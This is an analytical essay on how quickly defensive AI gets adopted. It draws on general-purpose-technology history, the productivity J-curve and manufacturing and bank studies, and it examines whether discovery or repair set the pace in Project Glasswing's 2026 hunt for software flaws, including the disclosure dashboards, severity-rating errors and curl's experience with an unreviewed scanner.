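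Another study that Agrawal and colleagues cite found that, to add an online sales channel successfully, firms had to offer products for a more varied group of customers. Inside companies, internet connections led inventors at different sites to collaborate more, but mainly when their interests already overlapped, which suggests that a firm might have to rethink where it locates its research groups. In each case, getting connected was easier than making the other changes, which depended on what the firm wanted to use the connection for.

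### When a precedent carries over

Agrawal and colleagues extend this point to all general-purpose technologies. A technology's benefit determines who wants it first and what they must change to use it, so each technology has its own pattern of adoption.

For AI, they identify the benefit as cheaper prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. They cite Bresnahan's 2020 argument that only IT companies had so far gained much productivity from AI. Google, Facebook and Amazon already had the data tools, and they could change their workflows and products to suit the predictions. His argument predates today's general models, and "prediction" describes a fraud score better than it describes a model that writes a software patch. But the reason he gave, that co-invention happened to be easy for these companies, doesn't depend on the type of model or on the term "prediction".

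More capable technology can also change how much co-invention is needed. In the earlier hospital example, doctors and administrators disagree about a patient with a 50% risk of a heart attack. Agrawal and colleagues show that they would agree if a nearly perfect tool put the risk at either 99% or 1%. Both groups would send the patient straight to the invasive procedure at 99% and home at 1%. A moderately better tool therefore creates a conflict that a much better one removes. They add in a footnote that a hospital that refuses the moderate tool may never collect the data needed to build the excellent one.

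This limits what we can learn about defensive AI from electrification and computing. A precedent applies only where the costs of co-invention are similar, and even then the benefits may go to different users. The claim that computers took decades averages over firms that only had to plug something in, firms that had to retrain everyone, and firms that had to renegotiate with their own sales agents.

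A software company that runs a model over its own code before release is in a fairly good position, because it employs people who can judge the findings and fix the code, and no customer has installed the release yet. The closest precedent is probably the insurer that was integrated with its agents. The EDK II repair looks more like the case of the independent agents, because the firmware suppliers, server makers and data centres each had to do work that partly benefited someone else. The history of computing gives no reason to expect these two uses of the same model to move at the same speed.

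The organisations that would gain most from defensive AI may not be able to act on what it finds. A small hospital or town council without security specialists might value an AI that looks for weaknesses in its systems far more than a bank with a large security team would, much as email was worth more to firms outside the big cities. If the AI's output were as easy to use as email, such places might adopt it first. But someone has to triage the possible weaknesses and act on them, and an organisation without that person is in much the same position as the hospitals that bought electronic records in cities where few people could make them work.

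## What does the productivity J-curve show, and does it predict slow deployment?

A firm that reorganises around a new technology spends much of its money on things its accounts don't record as assets, such as trained staff, new procedures and in-house software. Economists call these intangible capital. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how omitting this capital distorts productivity statistics. Measured productivity is too low while firms are building intangible capital and too high once they are using it. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

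The J-curve, now a common explanation for AI's modest effect on productivity, describes errors in measuring productivity. It doesn't cover how long adoption takes, so it isn't a forecast that AI defences will arrive late.

### How a firm can seem to get worse while improving

Suppose a firm has ten employees who each make 10 units of goods in the first year. Their true productivity then rises by 0.2 units every year. In years 2 and 3, one employee stops making goods and instead writes new procedures for working with AI. The finished procedures add as much output as one extra employee would in years 4 and 5, after which they are out of date.

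| Year | True productivity | Employees making goods | Help from the procedures, in employees | Goods made | Goods per employee on the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 9 | 0 | 91.8 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 9 | 0 | 93.6 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 10 | 1 | 116.6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 10 | 1 | 118.8 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 10 | 0 | 110.0 | 11.0 |

A statistician who counts only goods and payroll will report that productivity fell 8% in year 2 and rose 25% in year 4. The figures for years 2 and 3 leave out part of the output, because the firm was also producing procedures. In years 4 and 5, part of the input is missing, because the firm had the help of eleven workers but paid only ten.

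The firm never became less efficient, but in year 2 its customers got 91.8 units when they could have had 102. This matters for defence because procedures that a security team is still writing don't yet protect anyone.

### The formula

The general version starts from the usual calculation of TFP growth, in which labour and capital each count in proportion to their share of income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then add the intangible capital that firms produce each year to output, and the services of the intangible capital they already own to input. Every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income, so hidden output and the hidden income of capital are equal, and the two corrections carry the same weight. Subtracting measured from true TFP growth gives:

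$$g^{*}_{TFP} - g_{TFP} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\lambda_j}{z_j} - 1\right)\left(\frac{z_j I_j}{Y}\right)\left(g_{I_j} - g_K\right)$$

- The left side is true TFP growth minus measured TFP growth. If it is positive, the official figures are too gloomy.
- $\lambda_j/z_j$ compares what a unit of capital of type $j$ is worth once it is working inside a firm with what the firm paid for it. If a dollar of software adds $10 to the firm's value, the ratio is 10. Subtracting 1 leaves $9 of hidden value, which includes both intangible capital and the cost of disrupting work to install the software.
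- $z_j I_j/Y$ is visible investment in that type of capital as a share of measured output.
- $g_{I_j} - g_K$ is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock.
- The $\sum$ sign means adding up the results for every type of capital, such as software, hardware and research.

Suppose software investment is 2% of output and the ratio is 10. If investment grows 8% a year and the capital stock grows 3%, the formula gives an error of 9 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.9 percentage points, so true TFP growth of 1.5% would appear in the statistics as 0.6%. If investment growth later slows to 1% while the capital stock still grows 3%, the error changes sign and the same true growth appears as about 1.9%.

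The error disappears when investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, even if firms are still investing heavily in intangibles. Research and development (R&D) has large hidden assets attached to it, but it hardly affects the results because firms have invested in it steadily for decades.

### Estimating assets that nobody records

Investors will pay for a company's intangible capital even if its accountants leave it out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the market value of listed American companies between 1961 and 2017 with the assets on their books. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, while each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98, depending on what else the comparison held constant. They treated the excess over a dollar as a sign of investment missing from the books.

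They had no similar company data for software and computer hardware, which matter most to the result. For these they assumed a ratio of 10, guided by a 2002 study in which a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. That study's standard error was about $4, so its data are compatible with values from roughly $4 to $20.

With this assumption, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate in their revised working paper that TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. In the version published in 2021, they attribute the 2017 figure to intangibles related to hardware and software. Their first draft had given higher figures, 15.9% for 2004 and 22% for 2017. Both estimates fell by more than a quarter between drafts, which suggests that they depend a lot on the details of the method.

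Besides the ratio, these numbers depend on stock markets pricing companies correctly, so a bubble will look like a burst of intangible investment. A company that investors value highly because it has few competitors will also seem to have a lot of intangible capital, even if it has built very little. The calculation for software and hardware also keeps the ratio fixed over time, although a firm setting up its first computer system may need far more retraining than one replacing its fifth.

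The model also assumes that hidden investments will, on average, earn back what they cost. In the example, two years of one employee's time later saved two years of work. If the procedures had been useless, there would have been no upturn, but the first three rows of the table would have looked the same, so we can't tell from the early figures whether the investment was useful.

The J-curve doesn't explain the productivity slowdown after 2004 either. In the first draft, measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Correcting for intangibles made the drop larger, from 2.53% to 0.85%. Firms were already making many investments in the 1990s that the statistics missed, so counting them raised the earlier figure more than the later one.

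For AI itself, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated in the draft how much hidden investment would account for all of the recent slowdown in American economic growth. Companies' visible investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, and each of those dollars would have needed another $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They thought that plausible for 2017 but not for much of the slowdown before then. In their revised paper, they conclude that the effects of AI were "small but growing".

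### Why the curve has no timetable

A J-curve and slow adoption can each occur without the other. The firm in the table above adopted AI as soon as it could, in year 2, and still went through a dip. A factory owner who kept the old line shafts for thirty years would have had no dip, because an owner who isn't reorganising makes no investment that the statistics leave out. The J-curve also has no fixed timescale, since the table would be just as correct if each "year" were a month or a decade.

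In the formula, measured growth is furthest below true growth when investment is rising much faster than the existing stock of capital, which happens when adoption is fast rather than slow. If we could be sure that a poor productivity figure came from the J-curve, it would be evidence that firms were investing heavily in AI.

In the original paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe reorganising as a long process. In their model, investment is also more disruptive the faster a firm does it, so a firm can't copy a rival's capital immediately. That is a reason to expect firms to build up capital gradually, but it doesn't establish whether this takes six months or twenty years, and they leave the effects of investment timing to future research.

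In the original J-curve model, efficiency needn't fall at all, but later papers often blur this. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites the J-curve for the claim that firms adopting AI go through a temporary dip in efficiency, which may well happen. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) models delay more directly, and without a dip, by multiplying a firm's eventual gain from AI by a number that rises from zero to one in the years after adoption.

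A forecast of slow uptake of defensive AI therefore needs two more premises. The first is that similar technologies have been slow. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to raise productivity statistics in the American industrial revolution, and that the 25 years after the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine were a slump. These durations come from the historical record and can't be derived from any version of the formula.

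The other premise is that defence needs a lot of co-invention. This is probably true of installing repaired firmware on running servers. Banks' fraud checks probably need much less, so the model predicts a shallow dip for them, if any.

### Factories where the losses were real

The most detailed evidence that AI can make firms worse before it makes them better comes from American manufacturers. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which is still marked preliminary, uses a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and records that follow about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012. It covers machine vision, AI-guided maintenance, sales forecasting and similar tools that predate today's general models. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and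 that managers most often gave cost or the lack of a suitable use as the reason for not using it.

The study combines each plant's answers about AI into a single index. In the 2021 survey, a plant one standard deviation higher on this index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for size, industry, management practices and other digital technology. In the records that follow firms over time, productivity also fell in firms that adopted more AI, by about 2% between 2012 and 2017 relative to what would be expected from their earlier performance.

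A different method gave a loss of roughly 44%. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't. The second group used more AI, so if the managers' answers are related to productivity only through AI use, the comparison isolates the effect of AI. But managers who had never considered AI wouldn't name a lack of expertise either, and their plants might be less productive for other reasons. McElheran and colleagues partly address this by looking at small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the manager's answer wasn't linked to AI use and wasn't clearly linked to productivity.

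Even if the method is sound, the 44% figure applies to plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The estimated loss of profit for these plants was about $11 million, as much as an average plant's entire profit. The estimates of 1 to 2% are probably a better guide to what happened at most plants.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)". Adopting plants had more half-finished goods waiting between stages of production, bought more industrial robots and cut their workforces. This J-curve differs from the one in the table because a plant with a backlog of half-finished goods really is getting less out of its workers and machines. Some mismeasurement probably remains, since engineers who spent the year redesigning a production line would still look unproductive.

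Losses were largest in old plants. For those at least 25 years old, the method that gave the 44% figure implied a TFP loss of 68%, while younger plants showed no clear loss. About half of the difference seems to come from old plants dropping good management practices when they brought in AI. For example, fewer front-line workers reviewed the plant's performance figures, and fewer knew its production targets. The firm records show a similar pattern. Taken literally, those estimates mean that firms younger than about 13 years gained from AI straight away and older ones lost. Firms expanding into new markets also lost less.

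"AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The result for old plants suggests a danger for established security teams. A team might stop its weekly meeting about missing patches because a model now ranks them, and so lose the input of a colleague who knew which server was too risky to restart. This example is speculative, but old factories seem to have had similar losses.

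The later gains were modest. Between 2017 and 2021, firms one standard deviation higher in AI use grew faster by about 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in output per worker. We can't simply subtract these gains from the earlier losses, because the two sets of estimates control for different things. But the gains are much smaller than the losses, so although adopters were growing faster after a bad start, the estimates don't show that the average adopter had come out ahead by 2021.

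They also cover only firms that survived, which makes the recovery look better than it was. And the records don't show the year each firm adopted AI, so even McElheran and colleagues, who have the best evidence for a J-curve in AI, can't provide the timing of the upturn that a forecast would need.

### Banks, offices and the national figures

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, looked for a similar dip in 809 American financial institutions between 2018 and 2025. He estimates that adopting generative AI cut banks' return on equity, their profit relative to shareholders' capital, by 4.28 percentage points, with a drop of 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones. We can't tell from the drop whether the banks were building something valuable, because accountants usually treat the cost of training staff and connecting systems as an expense, which lowers reported profit either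 way.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mention generative AI, but a bank can mention the technology without using it. He treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the event that set off adoption, but interest rates were rising steeply at the time and several regional banks failed within the next six months. He also initially hypothesized that large banks would suffer more because their old systems are more complicated. When the results showed the opposite, he explained them by economies of scale. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the theory can accommodate either result, the one he found is only weak evidence for it.

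*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on use but none on the returns from it. OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote it using the company's own records. It found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for its business customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had signed up by June 2025, it grew about fourfold, so much of the increase came from existing customers using ChatGPT more. Listed companies that signed up were larger than others and spent more heavily on research and on selling and administration, spending that economists often use as a rough measure of investment in intangibles.

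This is very fast by the standards of electric motors, but a sevenfold increase in text doesn't mean that any company has reorganised. An employee who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email adds to the total without changing how the company works. Usage records can't show whether companies are also building new procedures and training staff at anything like this rate. If they are, the formula implies that official statistics are now understating productivity growth.

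Current productivity figures are inconclusive. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared revenue per employee in large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that it wasn't always higher in companies with deeper AI adoption. It suggests that the gains may not have arrived yet, or that outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found mixed results when it compared AI adoption in 2025 with productivity growth across sectors of the American economy.

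Supporters of the J-curve and people who think AI's economic benefits are exaggerated both expect weak early results. Such results therefore can't favour either view without a measure of the hidden investment.

### What would a security J-curve look like?

A security team that adopts AI also has to build things that don't appear in its accounts. It needs an accurate list of its machines, automated tests that show whether a fix breaks anything, and staff who can tell a serious flaw from a false alarm. While it builds these, spending rises and the number of breaches may not fall. The number could even rise, because better monitoring reveals break-ins the team would have missed, and because staff writing new procedures aren't installing patches.

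*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) interprets the unreliable results of AI-assisted programming as the bottom of a J-curve, where firms have the tools but lack clear specifications, good checking practices and rules for using them. It recommends a development method that would supply what is missing. This diagnosis may be right, but one could say the same about almost any tool that wasn't working well. Testing the claim requires a prediction of when the results should improve and for whom.

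Telling a dip from a failure is harder in security than in manufacturing, partly because serious breaches are rare. Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance of one each year, and a new AI system halves that. Its chance of going three years without a breach is 86% with the system and 73% without it, so its managers will learn almost nothing from their own record. Data from 100 such organisations would help, but even without the system, they would by chance have five or fewer breaches, rather than the expected ten, in about one year in seventeen.

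Attackers change as well. If they get better tools in the same year, a defence that works may only keep the number of breaches level, and the money will look wasted. A useless product could also appear to work if criminals were less active that year.

Economists could look for hidden assets in companies' share prices, but public hospitals and town councils have no share price. Even at a listed company, investors may undervalue preventing a breach, because patients and customers bear part of the harm.

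Official productivity figures are little help either. When the medical-records company Epic reportedly paused hundreds of projects to work on security, its engineers stopped producing things that customers pay for. If their work prevents an attack, the company avoids a loss, but the figures don't count that as output. Even when a defence succeeds, they could therefore show the J-curve's initial fall clearly but barely register the later rise.

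If an organisation is building up its defences, some things should improve before breaches fall. Its list of machines should become more complete, its staff should need less time to check each reported flaw, and fixes should reach its machines sooner. If spending has risen for a year and none of these has improved, the J-curve is probably the wrong explanation. An organisation could make this test fairer by writing down, before it buys the system, which of these it expects to change first and by what date, because afterwards almost any result can be explained as the bottom of the curve.

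## When AI searched software for flaws in 2026, did discovery or repair set the pace?

In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, roughly 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In the first month they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can check, report and fix them.

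Anthropic has an interest in this claim, because it implies the model is so good that only people are holding it back. The open-source results allow a partial check. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has followed them since the launch.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's dashboard counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produces as a candidate. Anthropic can pass a candidate to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem and, if it is real, writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic can also skip this check and send the candidate straight to the maintainers, as some have asked. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received had come by this direct route, according to the dashboard.

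Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic makes a flaw public, and may get 14 more if they are making progress on a fix. Once they release a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched if a fix appears after Anthropic sent the report, even if the maintainers never replied. It doesn't show how many users have installed the fix.

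Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the dashboard's totals for 22 May. The table compares them with the totals for 2 November, 164 days later.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
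| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | 3 |

For every 100 candidate flaws the models added, outside firms reviewed about 30 and maintainers patched fewer than four. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get its May candidates to maintainers at its pace so far. By November, the outside firms would have needed about three years to review the remaining candidates, even if the models had found nothing more.

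New candidates arrived faster in the autumn than these averages suggest. Anthropic had a little over 29,000 candidates on 8 October, so roughly 9,000 of the 15,000 new ones arrived in the last 25 days. Part of that increase may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The May total covered Mythos Preview, while the November total also includes later models of the same class and other Claude models. The table therefore can't show how much faster any single model became at finding flaws.

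Many of the reports were also too recent for maintainers to have dealt with. Anthropic's public list of findings had about 2,300 reports in early September, so more than half of the November total was less than 90 days old. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reports, and that share will probably rise as they work through the newer ones.

But recent reports can't explain the whole gap. Maintainers had received 1,596 findings by 22 May, more than five months (well over 90 days) before 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no recorded fix. Some may never have needed one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them unchecked. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement.

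Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported to them. The average can include only patched flaws, which were probably the easier ones to fix.

Findings are also delayed before they reach a maintainer. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of them by this route. The difference is an imprecise measure of the backlog because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported. A better measure is from May, when Anthropic counted 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it had not yet reported.

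So the delay in open source came after discovery, at more than one stage. Tripling the number of outside reviewers would have helped with the first queue but lengthened the next. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports they received as of May, but only 71% as of November. The drop is partly because many of the later reports were still new, but we would also expect it if maintainers were falling behind.

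### Why one count has 629 fixes and another has 217

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that after seven months Garrity could find only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one line for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's total of 629 comes from Anthropic, which does not name all the flaws it includes.

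The two sources give nearly the same number of findings received by maintainers. Garrity counted 4,866 that the ledger lists as reported but not fixed. Adding his count of 217 fixes gives 5,083, compared with 5,087 on the dashboard. So the sources differ on roughly 400 findings that the dashboard counts as patched and the ledger still lists as only reported.

Anthropic's disclosure rules explain some of them. The ledger hides the project and the type of flaw until the disclosure window closes, so that attackers can't use a flaw before people have installed the fix. A patch released in late October would count towards the 629 but might not yet appear among the 217.

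The rules probably don't account for all the patches missing from the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in early September the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. All 421 were more than 45 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger had gained only 15 fixes. Anthropic may have extended the wait for some patches, or later struck some out as duplicates. It may also be slow to update the ledger, which had received only two bulk updates by September and didn't match Anthropic's separate lists of published advisories. The dashboard's figure is probably closer to the number of flaws maintainers fixed, but outsiders can check only the ledger's.

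Some of the figures in Poireault's article are wrong. It lists the 4,866 reported findings as almost 13% of the 5,276 left in the ledger after duplicates and withdrawn entries are removed. They are 92% of those, and 13% of all 37,966 candidates. It also lists the 217 fixes as less than 0.5% of all candidates, when they are nearly 0.6%. And it reports 1,668 new duplicates in a ledger that, by its own count, contains only 1,654 duplicates.

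Dividing fixes by candidates is a bigger problem than these slips. Maintainers have never seen most of the candidates, so the percentage reflects Anthropic's speed as well as theirs. Fixes amount to 12% of what maintainers received by the dashboard's count, and 4% by the ledger's.

Garrity's criticism of the duplicates is stronger. Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed as real, but *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers may decline to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated others. It had claimed nearly 5,000 direct reports in October, and the November dashboard shows 3,225. Some maintainers had presumably spent time working out that two of Anthropic's reports described the same bug.

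Delay also leads to duplicate reports. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. As more researchers search the same code with similar models, maintainers are increasingly likely to already know about a flaw reported months after its discovery.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to having to take the data on trust. He wrote that there was "something fishy" about so many flaws and so few patches, and rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, which will let outsiders confirm later that nobody has changed the details. But a fingerprint can't show whether the flaw is serious or even real, so Schneier's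 complaint still stands for most of the findings.

### Organisations that repair their own code

If weak models were limiting repair, an organisation that adopted a better model and otherwise changed little should fix more flaws. Mozilla comes close to that case. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, a Swedish article from etn.se, reports that 180 of the 271 were serious, 80 moderate and 11 mild, and that Mozilla made 423 fixes across all versions of Firefox in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before.

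Mozilla may have moved extra engineers onto the work, but it can't have rebuilt its whole development process in a few weeks. It evidently could fix far more flaws than its earlier tools were finding, so discovery had been the limit for Firefox until the better model arrived.

Other companies have also repaired their own code quickly. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. In the three weeks after its release, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, while the dashboard for open-source projects had reached a total of 97 patched flaws. These customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to any paying customer but less capable than Mythos at finding the most sophisticated flaws. The product has since moved to the newer Mythos 5, but a person still has to approve each fix before deployment, according to SecurityWeek.

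Microsoft released fixes for nearly 1,100 flaws in November and more than 5,100 over the year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). AI tools seem to have found many of the flaws, and a large paid workforce kept up at least well enough to ship the fixes.

Anthropic attributes the difference to ownership. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it, but fixing open-source code usually requires volunteers, who work through the disclosure process with an outside party. This fits the history of computing, where insurers adopted the internet faster if they were integrated with the agents who sold their policies.

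But the two efforts differ in more than ownership. Nobody has published how many flaws Claude Security found, how serious they were or how many companies shared the work. If 500 companies each fixed about four minor bugs, 2,100 patches in three weeks would not be very impressive. A company can also quietly ignore a doubtful finding, while the open-source dashboard keeps such findings in its total.

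The number of flaws a model finds also depends on the code. Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox but very few in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received five findings that the model had labelled "confirmed" (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). After several hours of checking, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

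Firefox is a much larger program than curl, and curl's developers had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs that other AI tools had found over the previous eight to ten months. There may have been less left to find in curl. Stenberg told etn.se that he didn't know enough to explain the difference. He also saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the tools he had used before, though he thought AI tools were far better than traditional ones at finding flaws.

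A fair test of ownership would give a paid team and a volunteer team similar findings from the same model. Without such a test, the comparison supports Anthropic's explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap it accounts for. The comparison also counts against any claim that repair now sets the pace everywhere. A company with its own engineers may still gain a great deal from a better model, even though a project with 50 unread reports gains almost nothing.

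### Too few people, or models that can't judge their own work?

According to Anthropic, there are too few people to review findings and write patches. But people may be scarce only because the models leave them so much to do. If a model could discard false alarms, merge duplicates and rank the remaining findings, 27 outside reviews a day might be enough.

The high share of findings that survive review, 90.8% in May, seems to favour Anthropic, but the share could be much lower among the other 30,000 candidates. Echo, a software security company, warned that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. Anthropic asks for the most serious ones first, and the reviewers may also have received the most convincing ones.

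Claude's severity ratings were much less accurate. Help Net Security compared ratings for 27 published flaws and found that Mythos had overstated 13 and understated one. Only one of the eight flaws it had called critical kept that rating. Mythos described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks in Temporal Server, a program that runs automated workflows. Temporal's maintainers scored that flaw at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The final rating for a flaw in MinIO, a data storage system, was medium instead of critical, because an attacker would first need a top-level access token and could then only read data.

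In a larger set from the ledger, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some of this gap would appear even if Claude's ratings were right on average, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws Claude rates highest, and any rater's highest scores will include a lot of its overestimates. Experts also disagree, as they did over the Linux networking bug. But rating a 2.3 as critical is a large enough error to put the wrong work at the top of a maintainer's list.

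Both the Temporal and MinIO cases involved facts that are hard to learn from the source code, such as which credentials an attacker is likely to have. It's easier for a model to show that a flaw exists. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model over the Linux kernel and collected 2,300 candidate flaws. Its system reproduced 1,700 of them and built 948 working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, for about $1.2 million in total, according to Hackaday. A working attack is strong evidence that a flaw is real, and an engineer can run it to check.

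Models can therefore take over some of the reviewers' work, and perhaps much of it for flaws that somebody can demonstrate this way. They can't yet be trusted to decide which flaws deserve attention. That decision depends partly on how people use the software, which the maintainers may never have written down.

Both explanations are probably right at the review stage. Models with better judgement would waste fewer reviews, and more reviewers would clear the queue sooner. Anthropic sent many duplicates to maintainers even though software could probably have merged them, which suggests that its own process was also immature.

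Later in the process, the shortage of people explains more of the delay. The 827 serious flaws waiting in May had already passed a check, so the model's poor judgement can't have delayed them. Maintainers who asked for more time wanted it to design patches, not to deal with false alarms, although many had received plenty of those from other people's AI tools. Unless the models can also write reliable patches, better validation would mostly move findings from the validation queue to the next one.

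A survey by Echo gives a little support to the view that repair set the pace. Of more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States, 37% said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was that they found more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend next on more scanning. The survey is weak evidence, because Echo sells products for this problem and 37% is well short of a majority.

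The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits pay for more use of the model, which will help if it can save maintainers' time, but they don't pay for an extra maintainer.

### A scanner without human reviewers

In October, Anthropic made a change that partly tests these explanations. Its free Open Source Security Scanner searches the code of projects that sign up and emails the results to their maintainers without human review. Anthropic warned that reports might be wrong, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. If Anthropic's shortage of reviewers was the main obstacle, projects that join should receive useful findings sooner and fix more of them. If the models can't check their own findings, maintainers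 will probably have to do it instead.

In an early trial, professional testers examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical across 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. When a report included a working attack, he said, "that's basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer could verify it immediately.

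The curl project had a more mixed experience. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Press coverage that month used an interim count, in which Stenberg had gone through 34 of the 45, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

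The trial and curl's count are closer than they first appear, because most findings in both described a real problem (96 of 97 in the trial and 41 of 45 at curl). They differ on whether those problems were security flaws that needed reporting as such. The trial covered only findings the scanner rated serious, and outside testers judged them. At curl, the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and the judges were maintainers who had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

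Removing the outside reviewers may have hurt curl less than it seems. Their definition of a real flaw includes flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, so they might have approved many of the findings that Stenberg's team downgraded. They would surely have rejected some of the worst findings, and might have shortened the reports, which Stenberg found too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

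The team still moved quickly. Within 13 days of the email's arrival, it had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. That is more than two a day from one project, when the dashboard was adding about three patches a day from all 680 projects with reported flaws. Most of curl's fixes were for minor bugs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that open-source projects can work quickly if they have enough capable people and an established way of handling reports.

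We can learn only so much from the scanner, because Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. It isn't meant for projects without that capacity, which probably have most of the old reports still waiting. Unchecked findings also carry no 90-day deadline, so a project can leave them indefinitely. A high repair rate among the scanner's users would show that Anthropic's reviewers had been delaying well-organised projects, but we still wouldn't know what happens elsewhere.

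Later scans could reveal more about the models' judgement. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control and how the project rates severity. If curl supplies this information and the next batch contains far fewer trivial findings, the model was mainly missing facts about the project. Writing those facts down would then be a small co-invention that makes the same model more useful. If the next batch contains about as many trivial findings, the model probably can't use such guidance well enough yet. Stenberg may not wait long to find out, since he has said it would be reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial.

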